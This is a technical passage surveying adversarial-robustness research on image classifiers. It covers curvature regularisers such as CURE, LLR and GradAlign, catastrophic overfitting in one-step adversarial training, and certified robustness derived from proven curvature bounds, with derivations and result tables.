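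With thousands of pixel values, the penalty can miss many more directions. In practice, penalising a single direction worked better than this example suggests. During fine-tuning, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the full Frobenius norm from 100 random directions at each of 1,000 images. The norm fell along with the curvature in the penalised direction, while accuracy under PGD rose. Reducing curvature in one direction therefore seems to reduce it in others too, at least on average. The average can still be low when a few images have high curvature, and sampling random directions is unlikely to reveal a single sharp one.

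The penalty also compares the gradient only at the two ends of the step, so a change that reverses in between doesn't affect it. On the network with a bump on a flat surface, the gradient is zero at the image, so the penalty is zero even though an adversarial example lies 6/255 away. Since CURE applies the penalty only at training images, a low value there doesn't limit the curvature around a new image. In 2019, Qin and colleagues reduced the first weakness with a regulariser that searches the ball for the point where the loss departs most from a straight line.

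Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say their main purpose was to analyse adversarial training, not to outperform it, and they don't present the penalty as a certificate, so none of this makes CURE a failure by its own standard. They wanted to know whether the drop in curvature made adversarially trained networks robust or was merely a side effect. If it were only a side effect, lowering curvature in another way should not have helped much. Lowering it with CURE raised accuracy under attack from zero to well over 30%, and the result held up under AutoAttack, so the side-effect explanation looks unlikely.

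This experiment doesn't establish the stronger claim that lower curvature is the underlying effect in adversarial training. CURE gets most of the robustness by penalising changes in the gradient, but adversarial training may not get its robustness in the same way, and several points of accuracy remain unexplained. The penalty may also work partly by making the network less steep, since the curvature of the loss also depends on steepness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tracked curvature and accuracy during fine-tuning but did not report the length of the gradient, which is equally important in their theorem. An experiment that lowered curvature while holding the gradient's length and the loss gap fixed would be a cleaner test.

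Independent experiments give some support for using curvature penalties. In *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness* (2020), curvature regularisation remained stable at every penalty strength tested. At a strength of 6.4, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed changes averaging nearly 2.0 in magnitude to fool the network. The paper leaves curvature regularisation out of one multi-class comparison because implementing it for many classes seems to require approximations, as it does in CURE.

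Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hoped to use their regulariser later to train provably robust networks. A proof needs an upper bound on the curvature that holds everywhere between the image and the edge of the ball, but CURE's penalty only estimates the curvature from two points. Entesari and colleagues (2024) compute such a bound layer by layer in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*.

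## Local linearity and the collapse of cheap adversarial training

The PGD steps of the inner search take up most of the compute in adversarial training, so using fewer steps would greatly reduce it. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) examined how few steps are enough. They trained a large CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation limit of 8/255 with different numbers of PGD steps, then attacked each version with a much longer search that targeted every wrong class in turn.

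| PGD steps in training | Clean images | Under attack | Non-linearity γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.42% | 0.0% | about 10 |
| 2 | 83.67% | 0.0% | about 10 |
| 4 | 87.70% | 45.91% | about 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.20% | 46.03% | about 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.78% | 46.14% | about 0.1 |

Four steps gave almost the same robustness as sixteen, but two steps gave none. The quantity γ, which measures how far the loss departs from linearity inside the ball, was about a hundred times smaller with four steps than with two.

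### Why a short search rewards a bent loss

Suppose the loss depends on one pixel value $a$, which can rise by at most 0.3. As $a$ rises, the loss climbs in a straight line from 1.0 at the original image to 2.2 at the edge of the ball. FGSM jumps to the edge, so training penalises a high loss there. The network can reduce that loss by making the line less steep. If the line rises only to 1.3 at the edge, the loss is at most 1.3 everywhere in between, and the network is more robust.

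The network can also bend the loss. The loss might still climb to 1.8 at $a = 0.2$ and then drop to 0.5 at the edge. The starting slope is the same, so FGSM still steps to the edge, where it measures a loss of 0.5. Two steps of 0.15 also end at the edge. Steps of 0.05 would find the peak, but training doesn't use them.

In this example, making the loss curved lowers the training loss more than making it less steep. FGSM moves an image in a direction that initially increases the loss, so the attacked image can have a lower loss than the clean one only if the loss is curved. A network trained with FGSM may therefore classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones.

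### The measure γ and the bound it gives

Qin and colleagues defined γ as the largest error that the straight-line prediction makes anywhere in the ball. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss at the image $x$ and $\delta$ for the change to the image,

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top g\big|.$$

A γ of 10 is enormous. A loss of 10 means that the correct class has a probability of about 0.00005.

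A bound on the loss follows in two steps. The change in the loss is the predicted change plus the prediction error,

$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) = \delta^\top g + \big[\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top g\big],$$

and the size of the bracket is at most γ. Hence, for every change in the ball,

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \le |\delta^\top g| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x).$$

Under ℓ∞, the predicted change is at most ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, so the loss in the ball never exceeds $\ell(x) + \varepsilon\|g\|_1 + \gamma$.

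For the toy image with loss $0.2 + 2a - b + 10a^2$ and a limit of 0.1, the slopes contribute 0.3 and γ is 0.1. The bound is therefore $0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6$, which is exactly the highest loss within the limit. For the variant with $10(a+b)^2$ in place of $10a^2$, CURE's penalty was zero despite the curvature, but γ is 0.4. The bound is 0.9, above the true maximum of 0.7, because the slopes and the curvature raise the loss most at different corners of the ball.

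If this bound stayed below ln 2, or about 0.69, it would prove that the ball contains no adversarial example. But nobody knows γ, because it is the maximum over the whole ball of a function as complicated as the loss. Qin and colleagues estimated it with 50 steps of gradient search. If the search stops before reaching the maximum, the estimate of γ is too low, and so is the bound.

Gradient search can badly underestimate γ, as it does for the network with a bump on a flat surface. That network's loss at the original image is 0.31 and its gradient there is zero, so the search finds no departure from the straight line. The estimated bound is therefore also 0.31, which seems to prove the image safe, but the loss at the centre of the bump is 3.05, so the true γ is 2.74. Training also shares a limit with CURE's penalty, because it keeps γ low only around the training images.

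### Training with the local linearity regulariser

Qin and colleagues turned the bound into a training method, the local linearity regulariser (LLR). Apart from a constant weight on the first term, it minimises

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon, x) + \mu\,|\delta_*^\top g|,$$

where $\delta_*$ is the change at which the search found the largest prediction error. The second term makes the loss straighter and the third makes it less steep in the direction of $\delta_*$. The search starts from a random point because at the centre of the ball the prediction error has no slope to follow.

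The third term is partly redundant. A low γ also limits the slope, because steepness adds to the curvature of the cross-entropy loss. Using a quadratic model of the loss, Qin and colleagues derived

$$|\delta^\top g| \le \sqrt{\frac{2(\gamma + e)}{p_y}},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $e$ is the model's error, which is unknown. In their experiments, penalising γ alone gave 49.38% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adding the third term raised it to 51.13%. On ImageNet the third term mattered more and raised robust accuracy from 41.3% to 47.0%.

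For a fair comparison on CIFAR-10, they retrained the older methods on the same larger network, with a smooth activation function in place of the ReLU. These are the results at 8/255 under their strongest attack:

| Training | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | 84.45% | 45.51% |
| Adversarial | 85.27% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 52.81% |

LLR has a smaller lead over the published TRADES network, which has a different shape and reached 52.58% under the same attack. LLR needed 15 search steps per update for its result, so it saved little or no computation.

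On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, LLR with two search steps trained in 7 hours, while adversarial training with 30 steps took 36 hours on the same 128 processors. LLR was also more accurate, at 47.0% under attack and 72.7% on clean images, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training. These accuracies were measured on 1,000 images, using an attack that did not target each wrong class separately, which would have taken days with 1,000 classes. LLR lost its advantage at 16/255.

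LLR tolerates a short search better than adversarial training does, but it also fails when the search is too short. With two steps on CIFAR-10, LLR reached 44.50% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training scored zero. With one step, LLR reached only 1.6%. The search for the largest prediction error can evidently be too weak, in which case a low estimate of γ is only weak evidence that the true γ is low.

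### Catastrophic overfitting

In 2020 Wong and colleagues observed that networks trained with one-step FGSM first become fairly robust, then lose nearly all of that robustness within an epoch, which they called catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then the two attacks had been almost equally strong, with average losses never more than 5% apart.

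They tracked the shape of the loss through gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point $x + \eta$ in the ball:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla \ell(x),\, \nabla \ell(x+\eta)\big)\big].$$

It is 1 if the loss is linear across the ball and near 0 if the two gradients are almost at right angles. During the collapse it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. Unlike γ, it needs no search, but it reflects typical points rather than the worst one.

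Wong and colleagues proposed starting FGSM from a random point and thought this worked because it made the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by forcing every PGD training example onto a corner of the ball, which removes the variety inside the ball. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so that variety was not essential.

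They argue that a random start helps because it makes the total change shorter. The step often carries a pixel past the limit, and the projection cuts off the excess. With a limit of 8/255, the average change is about as long as an FGSM step of 7/255, and the straight-line prediction is more accurate over a shorter distance. When they stopped both runs before any collapse, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness matched the random start, with 45.4% robust accuracy against 45.6%. A random start raised the largest limit at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

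### A collapse caused by one filter

Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at 10/255 in a network with a single convolutional layer of four 3-by-3 filters. After the collapse, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing a pixel with its neighbours. Its weights and the weights on its output kept growing, unlike those of the other three. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

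A Laplace filter is very sensitive to noise. One with a weight of 8 on the central pixel and −1 on each of the eight neighbours outputs zero on a uniform patch of any brightness. Random noise of up to ten colour steps per pixel typically shifts that output by about 49 steps, but shifts a simple average of the nine pixels by about 2.

On clean images, the filter's output in the trained network was mostly negative, so the ReLUs after it were mostly off. A little noise switched nearly half of these ReLUs on, and since each one contributes to the gradient only when it is on, the gradient changed almost completely. FGSM computes the gradient before it perturbs the image, so its step follows a gradient that no longer applies at the perturbed image.

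Networks don't begin in this state. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a one-layer convolutional network with random weights, many filters and many patches has an alignment of at least 0.5, and their ResNet-18 started at 0.85. This explains why FGSM training works at first. However, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not remove a single cause of low gradient alignment from a deep network, so they penalised low alignment directly. Their regulariser, GradAlign, adds to the FGSM training loss a multiple of one minus the cosine between the gradients at the image and at one random point. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with each method and attacked each trained network using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

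| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Attacked, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps, with GradAlign | 81.2% | 47.8% | 61.4% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

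GradAlign prevented the collapse at both limits, and also at 24/255 and 32/255, although little robustness remained by then. At 32/255, accuracy was 23.1% on clean images and 12.9% under attack, compared with 10% for guessing. With AutoAttack, GradAlign's accuracy under attack fell to 44.5% at 8/255 and 20.6% at 16/255.

The GradAlign penalty makes FGSM training about three times slower, roughly as slow as five-step PGD training, because the weight update has to differentiate through gradients. At 8/255, two-step PGD is faster and slightly better, so GradAlign is useful mainly at larger perturbation limits, where two-step training becomes unreliable. On house numbers at 12/255, GradAlign scored 24.0% against 38.3% for ten-step PGD.

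The 48.4% for two-step PGD contradicts the 0.0% that Qin and colleagues measured. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the difference to training details. They used a learning-rate schedule that may act like early stopping, and they took plain sign steps of half the distance limit, whereas Qin and colleagues used the Adam optimiser. Two-step PGD can therefore work at 8/255, but at 16/255 even the tuned version averaged only 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs.

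Other penalties on the gradient can also prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added CURE's penalty to FGSM training and got robust accuracy of 47.3% at 8/255 and 25.4% at 16/255. Penalising the gradient's length worked at 8/255 but gave erratic results at 16/255. They suggest that GradAlign did better because it depends only on the gradient's direction.

### Whether a robust network needs a straight loss

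High alignment keeps the one-step attack accurate, so its examples are useful for training. It doesn't make a network robust by itself, because a locally linear loss can still be steep.

Sivashankar and Selvam (2022), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, conclude that local linearity is probably sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but not necessary. They trained a five-layer network with FGSM at 16/255. With GradAlign, gradient alignment stayed high and robustness never fell. Without it, robustness kept rising for a while after alignment had dropped considerably. Robustness later declined, then recovered between about epochs 20 and 60, although alignment was by then almost zero.

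This is weak evidence. The network was much less accurate than a ResNet-18, and the researchers measured robustness with ten steps of PGD on 1,000 images. PGD may miss adversarial examples on a network with almost no alignment, so some of the recovered robustness could be gradient masking. Running AutoAttack on the recovered network would help to show whether it is.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compared the paths that PGD takes on small Fashion-MNIST networks. One network was trained against PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.1 and another with a limit of 0.2. When attacked at 0.2, the first kept 8.4% accuracy and the second 68.2%, but the loss along the attack rose in nearly the same way on both, ending at averages of 0.39 and 0.44. Durgule concludes that such paths do not measure robustness.

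The comparison is less striking because Durgule recorded those paths at a limit of 0.1. The two networks are about equally robust at that distance, with 73.0% and 75.3% accuracy, so we would expect similar losses. The gradient paths differed greatly, although the study's summary also describes them as similar. At the first step, the cosine between successive gradients averaged 0.76 on the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 on the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 therefore had the less stable gradient, even though it was far more robust at 0.2. This fits the view that robustness doesn't require a straight loss, but the earlier reservation still applies, because Durgule tested robustness only with 20 steps of PGD and three restarts.

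### Cheaper and more adaptive remedies

In *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, Li and Yu (2022) tried to get GradAlign's stability with less computation. They penalised the prediction error that defines γ, but searched for it with a single step. An epoch took 1.5 minutes, compared with 3.3 for GradAlign. Their best version also stops the training loss from falling below a set level. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it reached 50.9% accuracy under PGD, against 46.8% for GradAlign, and 45.8% under AutoAttack, against 44.1%. Without the limit on the loss, the lead under AutoAttack was only 0.2 points.

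*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) studies "abnormal" training examples, on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. This can happen when the loss is curved, as with the pixel whose loss fell from 1.0 to 0.5. Lin found that abnormal examples are closely tied to the onset of the collapse, and that training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which creates more of them. Suppressing them can prevent the collapse.

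Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found direct evidence of the bend in the loss. They attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, so the network had learned to resist steps close to the training length but not shorter ones. They call this epsilon overfitting.

Their method, SORA, shortens the step when the loss bends. If the slope along a step of length α changes from $s$ to $s'$, and the loss is quadratic, its peak lies at

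$$\frac{\alpha}{1 - s'/s}.$$

For the loss $1 + 4a - 20a^2$, a step of 0.3 changes the slope from 4 to −8. The formula gives 0.3/3 = 0.1, the location of the peak. One-step training already computes both gradients, one to make the attack and one while updating the weights, so the formula requires almost no extra computation. SORA averages the slope ratio over earlier batches, replaces α with a constant, and draws a random step up to the resulting length for each pixel value.

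The cosine between the same two gradients also serves as a warning. In one FGSM run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under FGSM.

Adapting the step made little difference on CIFAR-10, where SORA used the longest allowed step almost throughout, but it mattered on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images. At 8/255 SORA kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Lin's method and N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise before the step, each kept 1.9%. Teymourian and colleagues searched but found no settings for the older methods that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere. A remedy that is stable on CIFAR-10 can evidently fail on other images at the same distance limit.

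### Why training does not undo the collapse

Once the loss has become locally nonlinear, one-step training rarely makes it linear again. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked for the reason in the weights. During FGSM training, Pan saved the current weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of recent ones. The current weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two saves, while the averaged weights' accuracy stayed at 44–46%.

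Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the way, while robustness fell by about 70%. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the optimiser back towards the averaged weights. This account is compatible with the one based on linearity, since the direction of the one-step attack began to diverge from the PGD direction 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell.

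*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a hidden trigger pattern.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best. This works only while the average is still robust, and in plain FGSM training it soon stops being robust. Pan therefore combined the reset with two penalties on the difference between the network's scores for clean and attacked images. The table compares this combined method with earlier ones under AutoAttack at 8/255. ELLE is a 2024 regulariser for local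 linearity, and NuAT penalises score differences much as Pan's method does.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| ELLE | 32.5% | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

FGSM scores well above zero here because the benchmark keeps the saved version with the best validation accuracy, usually one from before the collapse. ELLE's CIFAR-10 results had a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that at least one run collapsed. GradAlign was stable on all three datasets but no longer ranked near the top.

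Pan's method matches multi-step training with about half the computation. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed with the penalties alone, and none of four collapsed with the reset added. The reset never triggered on the other two datasets, so those results come from the penalties. The reset is not a complete safeguard, because one collapsed run kept high validation accuracy under PGD while losing its robustness on test images.

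There is less evidence at larger distance limits. Lin's experiments include 16/255, where one-step training with a random start collapsed in the ninth epoch. Pan's comparison uses only 8/255, as do the main comparisons by Teymourian and colleagues. GradAlign fell about four points short of ten-step PGD at 16/255, and these comparisons don't show whether the newest methods would close that gap.

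## What a proven bound on curvature guarantees

CURE, LLR and GradAlign estimate how much the gradient changes by comparing a few points in the ball, so they can miss high curvature elsewhere. A proven upper bound on curvature holds at every point in the ball and yields a robustness certificate.

### From curvature to a certificate

Let $f$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of one wrong class. At the image, $f$ has the value $m$ and its gradient has the ℓ2 length $g$. Suppose that no eigenvalue of its Hessian exceeds $K$ in absolute value anywhere in the ball. Along a straight path from the image, $f$ falls at a rate of at most $g$ to begin with, and that rate grows by at most $K$ per unit of distance. After a distance $r$,

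$$f \ge m - g\,r - \tfrac{1}{2}K r^2.$$

The right-hand side is positive, and the wrong class therefore stays behind, as long as

$$r < \frac{\sqrt{g^2 + 2Km} - g}{K}.$$

The smallest of these distances over all wrong classes is a certificate, provided that $K$ holds at least that far out.

This expression has the same form as the lower bound in the CURE theorem, with $m$ in place of the loss gap. With $m = g = K = 1$, both give 0.73. The CURE theorem uses the curvature at the image and assumes that the loss is exactly quadratic, whereas this derivation holds for any function whose curvature stays below $K$. Using scores instead of the loss also removes an earlier error. For a linear classifier with a margin of 5 and a weight vector of length 1, the quadratic model of the log loss gave a distance to the boundary of 13.4. The scores have no curvature, so the certificate is $m/g = 5$, which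 is the true distance.

Neither very large scores nor a flat surface can inflate this certificate. Multiplying every score by 100 also multiplies $m$, $g$ and $K$ by 100, so the certified distance stays the same. In the network with a bump on a flat surface, CURE's penalty at the image was zero. The margin there is 1, the gradient is zero, and the nearest error is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.65. Any smooth version of that network with the same margin, gradient and error distance must curve enough to reach the error, so its $K$ is at least 4.7 and its certificate is at most 0.65.

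The certificate $m/L$, which CLEVER tries to estimate, uses only the Lipschitz constant $L$, a bound on the slope. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out that the curvature method can certify a larger distance because it also uses the gradient at the image, which is easy to compute. Entesari and colleagues derived a condition for the curvature certificate to be at least as large as $m/L$, which simplifies to $K \le 2L(L-g)/m$. With $m = g = 1$ and $L = 2$, the slope bound alone certifies a distance of 0.5, and the curvature certificate is larger whenever $K$ is below 4.

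### Making the search convex

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, used a curvature bound to search for the nearest point $x$ on the boundary, where $f(x) = 0$. The search is hard because the boundary can have any shape. They replaced the condition $f(x) = 0$ with a term in the objective, weighted by a number η:

$$d(\eta) = \min_x \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - x_0\|^2 + \eta f(x).$$

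On the boundary the second term is zero, so the objective there equals half the squared distance. The minimum over all points can't be higher than that, so every η gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary.

Computing $d(\eta)$ is normally as hard as the original search. But the Hessian of the objective is the identity matrix plus $\eta$ times the Hessian of $f$. If the eigenvalues of $f$'s Hessian lie between $-K$ and $K$, and $\eta$ is between $-1/K$ and $1/K$, then the objective's Hessian has no negative eigenvalues and the objective is convex. Every local minimum is therefore global, and gradient descent finds the lowest point. Singla and Feizi try up to 30 values of $\eta$, halving the range each time, and take up to 20 descent steps for each.

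If the objective's lowest point for some η lies exactly on the boundary, that point is provably the nearest boundary point, because its distance from the input equals the lower bound. For example, a single pixel value with $f(t) = 1 - t - t^2/2$ has $K = 1$. For η = 0.42 the objective is lowest at $t = 0.73$, where $f$ is zero, and no nearer point can change the answer.

This happens only if the boundary is close enough relative to the length of the gradient there. At the nearest boundary point, η equals the distance divided by the gradient's length, so the proof works when $K$ times the distance is at most that length. Otherwise the search stops before it reaches the boundary, but the distance it covered is still a valid certificate.

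Singla and Feizi tested fully connected sigmoid networks with 1,024 neurons per layer on MNIST. Without a curvature penalty, the search found the provably nearest boundary point for 2.24% of images on the two-layer network and 0.01% on the four-layer network. With the penalty, these percentages rose to 44.17% and 19.53%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.5 and 3.0 points. On the penalised networks, a similar search found the provably worst point in a ball of radius 0.5 for every image.

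The method applies to smooth networks and gives an exact answer only when the curvature is low enough, so it doesn't contradict the NP-completeness of exact search on ReLU networks.

### Bounding the Hessian layer by layer

The certificate needs a value of $K$ that holds at every input, and no amount of sampling can supply one. Singla and Feizi derived it from the weights. They wrote the Hessian of each score as a sum with one term per hidden layer, and bounded each term by the product of three quantities:

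- the square of the most that the layers up to and including this one can stretch a change in the input,
- the largest second derivative of the activation function,
- the most that the score can respond to one neuron in this layer.

The stretch is squared because curvature is a second derivative, and each differentiation contributes one factor of the stretch. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices by the activation's steepest slope gives an upper bound on the stretch.

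A chain with a single neuron in each hidden layer shows how the bound can grow with depth. The activation is softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU with a slope of at most 1 and a second derivative of at most 1/4. If every weight is 2, the bound is 2 with two layers of weights, 12 with three and 56 with four. If every weight is 1, the corresponding bounds are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

The same growth appears in trained networks. The table lists results for Singla and Feizi's sigmoid networks on MNIST, all trained on worst-case points found by their convex search. The measured curvature is the highest at any test image, averaged over pairs of classes.

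| Layers | Penalty weight | Measured curvature | Proven bound | Clean images | Certified, ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 7.2 | 72 | 98.77% | 95.04% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 98.57% | 95.59% |
| 3 | 0 | 19 | 3,295 | 98.52% | 0.00% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 98.23% | 94.99% |
| 4 | 0 | 87 | 343,582 | 98.22% | 0.00% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 97.83% | 93.41% |

When a four-layer network is trained without a curvature penalty, the proven bound is about 4,000 times the measured curvature, which is too loose to certify any predictions. Adding the bound to the training loss brings it within a factor of six of the measured curvature and lowers clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Standard adversarial training doesn't tighten the bound in this way. A three-layer network trained against PGD had 96.14% accuracy under attack, but its certified accuracy was zero.

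At a larger ℓ2 limit of 1.58, Singla and Feizi certified 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19% of MNIST images for networks with two, three and four layers. The better of two earlier certified training methods reached about 45% at each depth and had lower clean accuracy. The lead was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, at 49.6% against 48.08% for four-layer networks.

Unless they specify otherwise, Singla and Feizi compute the certificates behind these percentages only against the class with the second-highest score. That class is usually the easiest to reach, but another may have a nearer boundary, so a complete certificate has to check all nine wrong classes. They left CIFAR-10 out of the main comparison because shallow fully connected networks perform poorly on it.

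### Why a large penalty makes gradient ascent reliable

The convexity argument also explains the guarantee that Sinha and colleagues proved for adversarial training. Their distance penalty lowers every eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian by γ. If γ exceeds the largest curvature, all the eigenvalues are negative. The penalised loss then has a single peak, and the error of gradient ascent shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step.

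For the toy image with loss $0.2 + 2a - b + 10a^2$ and γ = 40, the peak was at $a = 0.1$, $b = -0.025$. With a step size of 1/40, gradient ascent reaches the correct $b$ in one step and halves the error in $a$ at each step.

The peak also bounds the unpenalised loss. Its height is 0.3125, so the loss at any point is at most 0.3125 plus the penalty there. The peak is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.103, where the penalty is 0.2125 and the bound equals the loss, 0.525. At other distances the bound still holds but is looser. Averaging the bound over images gives the certificate of Sinha and colleagues, which holds even if the attacker changes some images more than others, as long as the average penalty stays within a set budget.

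A sharply curved loss requires a large γ. The length of the change at the peak equals the slope of the loss there divided by γ, so a large γ limits the protection to small changes.

Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the condition on γ approximately, by computing Hessians at the training images. Like CURE's penalty, this check has the weakness of measuring curvature only at individual points. The guarantee is complete only with a proven upper bound on the curvature of the loss.

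### What low curvature costs

A curvature bound rules out the ReLU because its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so no finite $K$ exists. Designers have to use smooth activation functions such as softplus, the sigmoid or tanh instead. The method by Entesari and colleagues only requires the slope to change at a limited rate, so it also allows functions such as the ELU, which has no second derivative at zero.

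Low curvature also limits what a network can represent. Suppose three images lie on a line, each a distance $D$ from the next, and the middle one belongs to a different class from the outer two. If a network classifies all three correctly by a margin of $m$, the difference between the two classes' scores must fall by $2m$ from the first image to the second, then rise by $2m$ from the second to the third. This requires $K \ge 4m/D^2$.

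When Singla and Feizi raised the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.07 on the four-layer sigmoid network, the proven bound fell from 10.2 to 2.7. But clean accuracy also fell, from 97.83% to 96.08%, and certified accuracy fell from 93.41% to 90.67%.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the curvature of the activation function using a family of smooth functions whose largest second derivative they could set. They trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was highest when this derivative was between 4 and 10, and the pattern held for two architectures and three training methods. The largest second derivative of ordinary softplus is 0.25, far below this range.

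Yu and colleagues suggest that too little curvature limits what the network can express, while too much makes the loss sharper. But they measured sharpness as the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, not the input. They also trained each setting only once because training took so much computation, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance.

The activation function also doesn't determine the network's input curvature by itself. With softplus, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones has the same effect as doubling the activation's largest second derivative. The study is therefore evidence that the choice of activation matters for adversarial training, but it doesn't establish the best value of $K$.

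### Low curvature with a steep gradient

CURE may lower the curvature of the loss by making it straighter or merely less steep. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues, 2022) separates these effects by dividing the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, by the length of the gradient. This normalised curvature does not change when the function is scaled.

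They bounded it by a sum over layers, much as Singla and Feizi did, and designed a network in which training can lower each part. Its convolutional and fully connected layers stretch no input by more than a factor of 1. Its batch normalisation layers can stretch inputs by a larger factor, which the network learns and the training loss penalises. Its activation is a shifted softplus with an adjustable curvature β,

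$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1 + e^{\beta x}}{2},$$

which approaches the straight line $x/2$ as β goes to zero and the ReLU as β grows. The network learns β in each layer, and the training loss penalises large values.

The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The attack is PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 0.2, well below the usual 0.5.

| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Clean images | PGD |
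|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 38.1% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 45.0% |

Lowering normalised curvature by a factor of four while the gradient stayed large gained less than two points. Once the gradient was small, lower curvature added another 4.6 points. The certificate formula predicts this, because when $g^2$ is much larger than $2Km$, the distance is close to $m/g$ and $K$ has little effect on it.

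CURE more than halved the gradient's length and did about as well as a plain gradient penalty. Much of its benefit in this experiment may therefore have come from making the loss less steep. The evidence is limited to PGD and small changes, and doesn't establish how CURE works at 8/255.

Srinivas and colleagues do not certify any images, and their penalty is a simplified version of the bound. In the networks they checked, the gradient and the Hessian were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images. A small penalty during training can therefore badly understate the curvature around new images, which is a reason to prefer bounds that hold everywhere.

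### Newer bounds and the best certified accuracy

Entesari and colleagues extended curvature bounds to convolutional and residual networks. If an inner part of a network has slope at most $L_1$ and curvature at most $K_1$, and the outer part has $L_2$ and $K_2$, the curvature of the whole is at most

$$L_2 K_1 + K_2 L_1^2.$$

Applying this repeatedly gives a bound for any depth. If no layer stretches its input, the bound is the sum of the layers' curvatures. Fixing one end of each comparison at the image being certified tightens the bound. For example, a straight line between two points on the tanh curve can have a slope of up to 1, but if one of the points is at input 2, the slope is always below 0.582.

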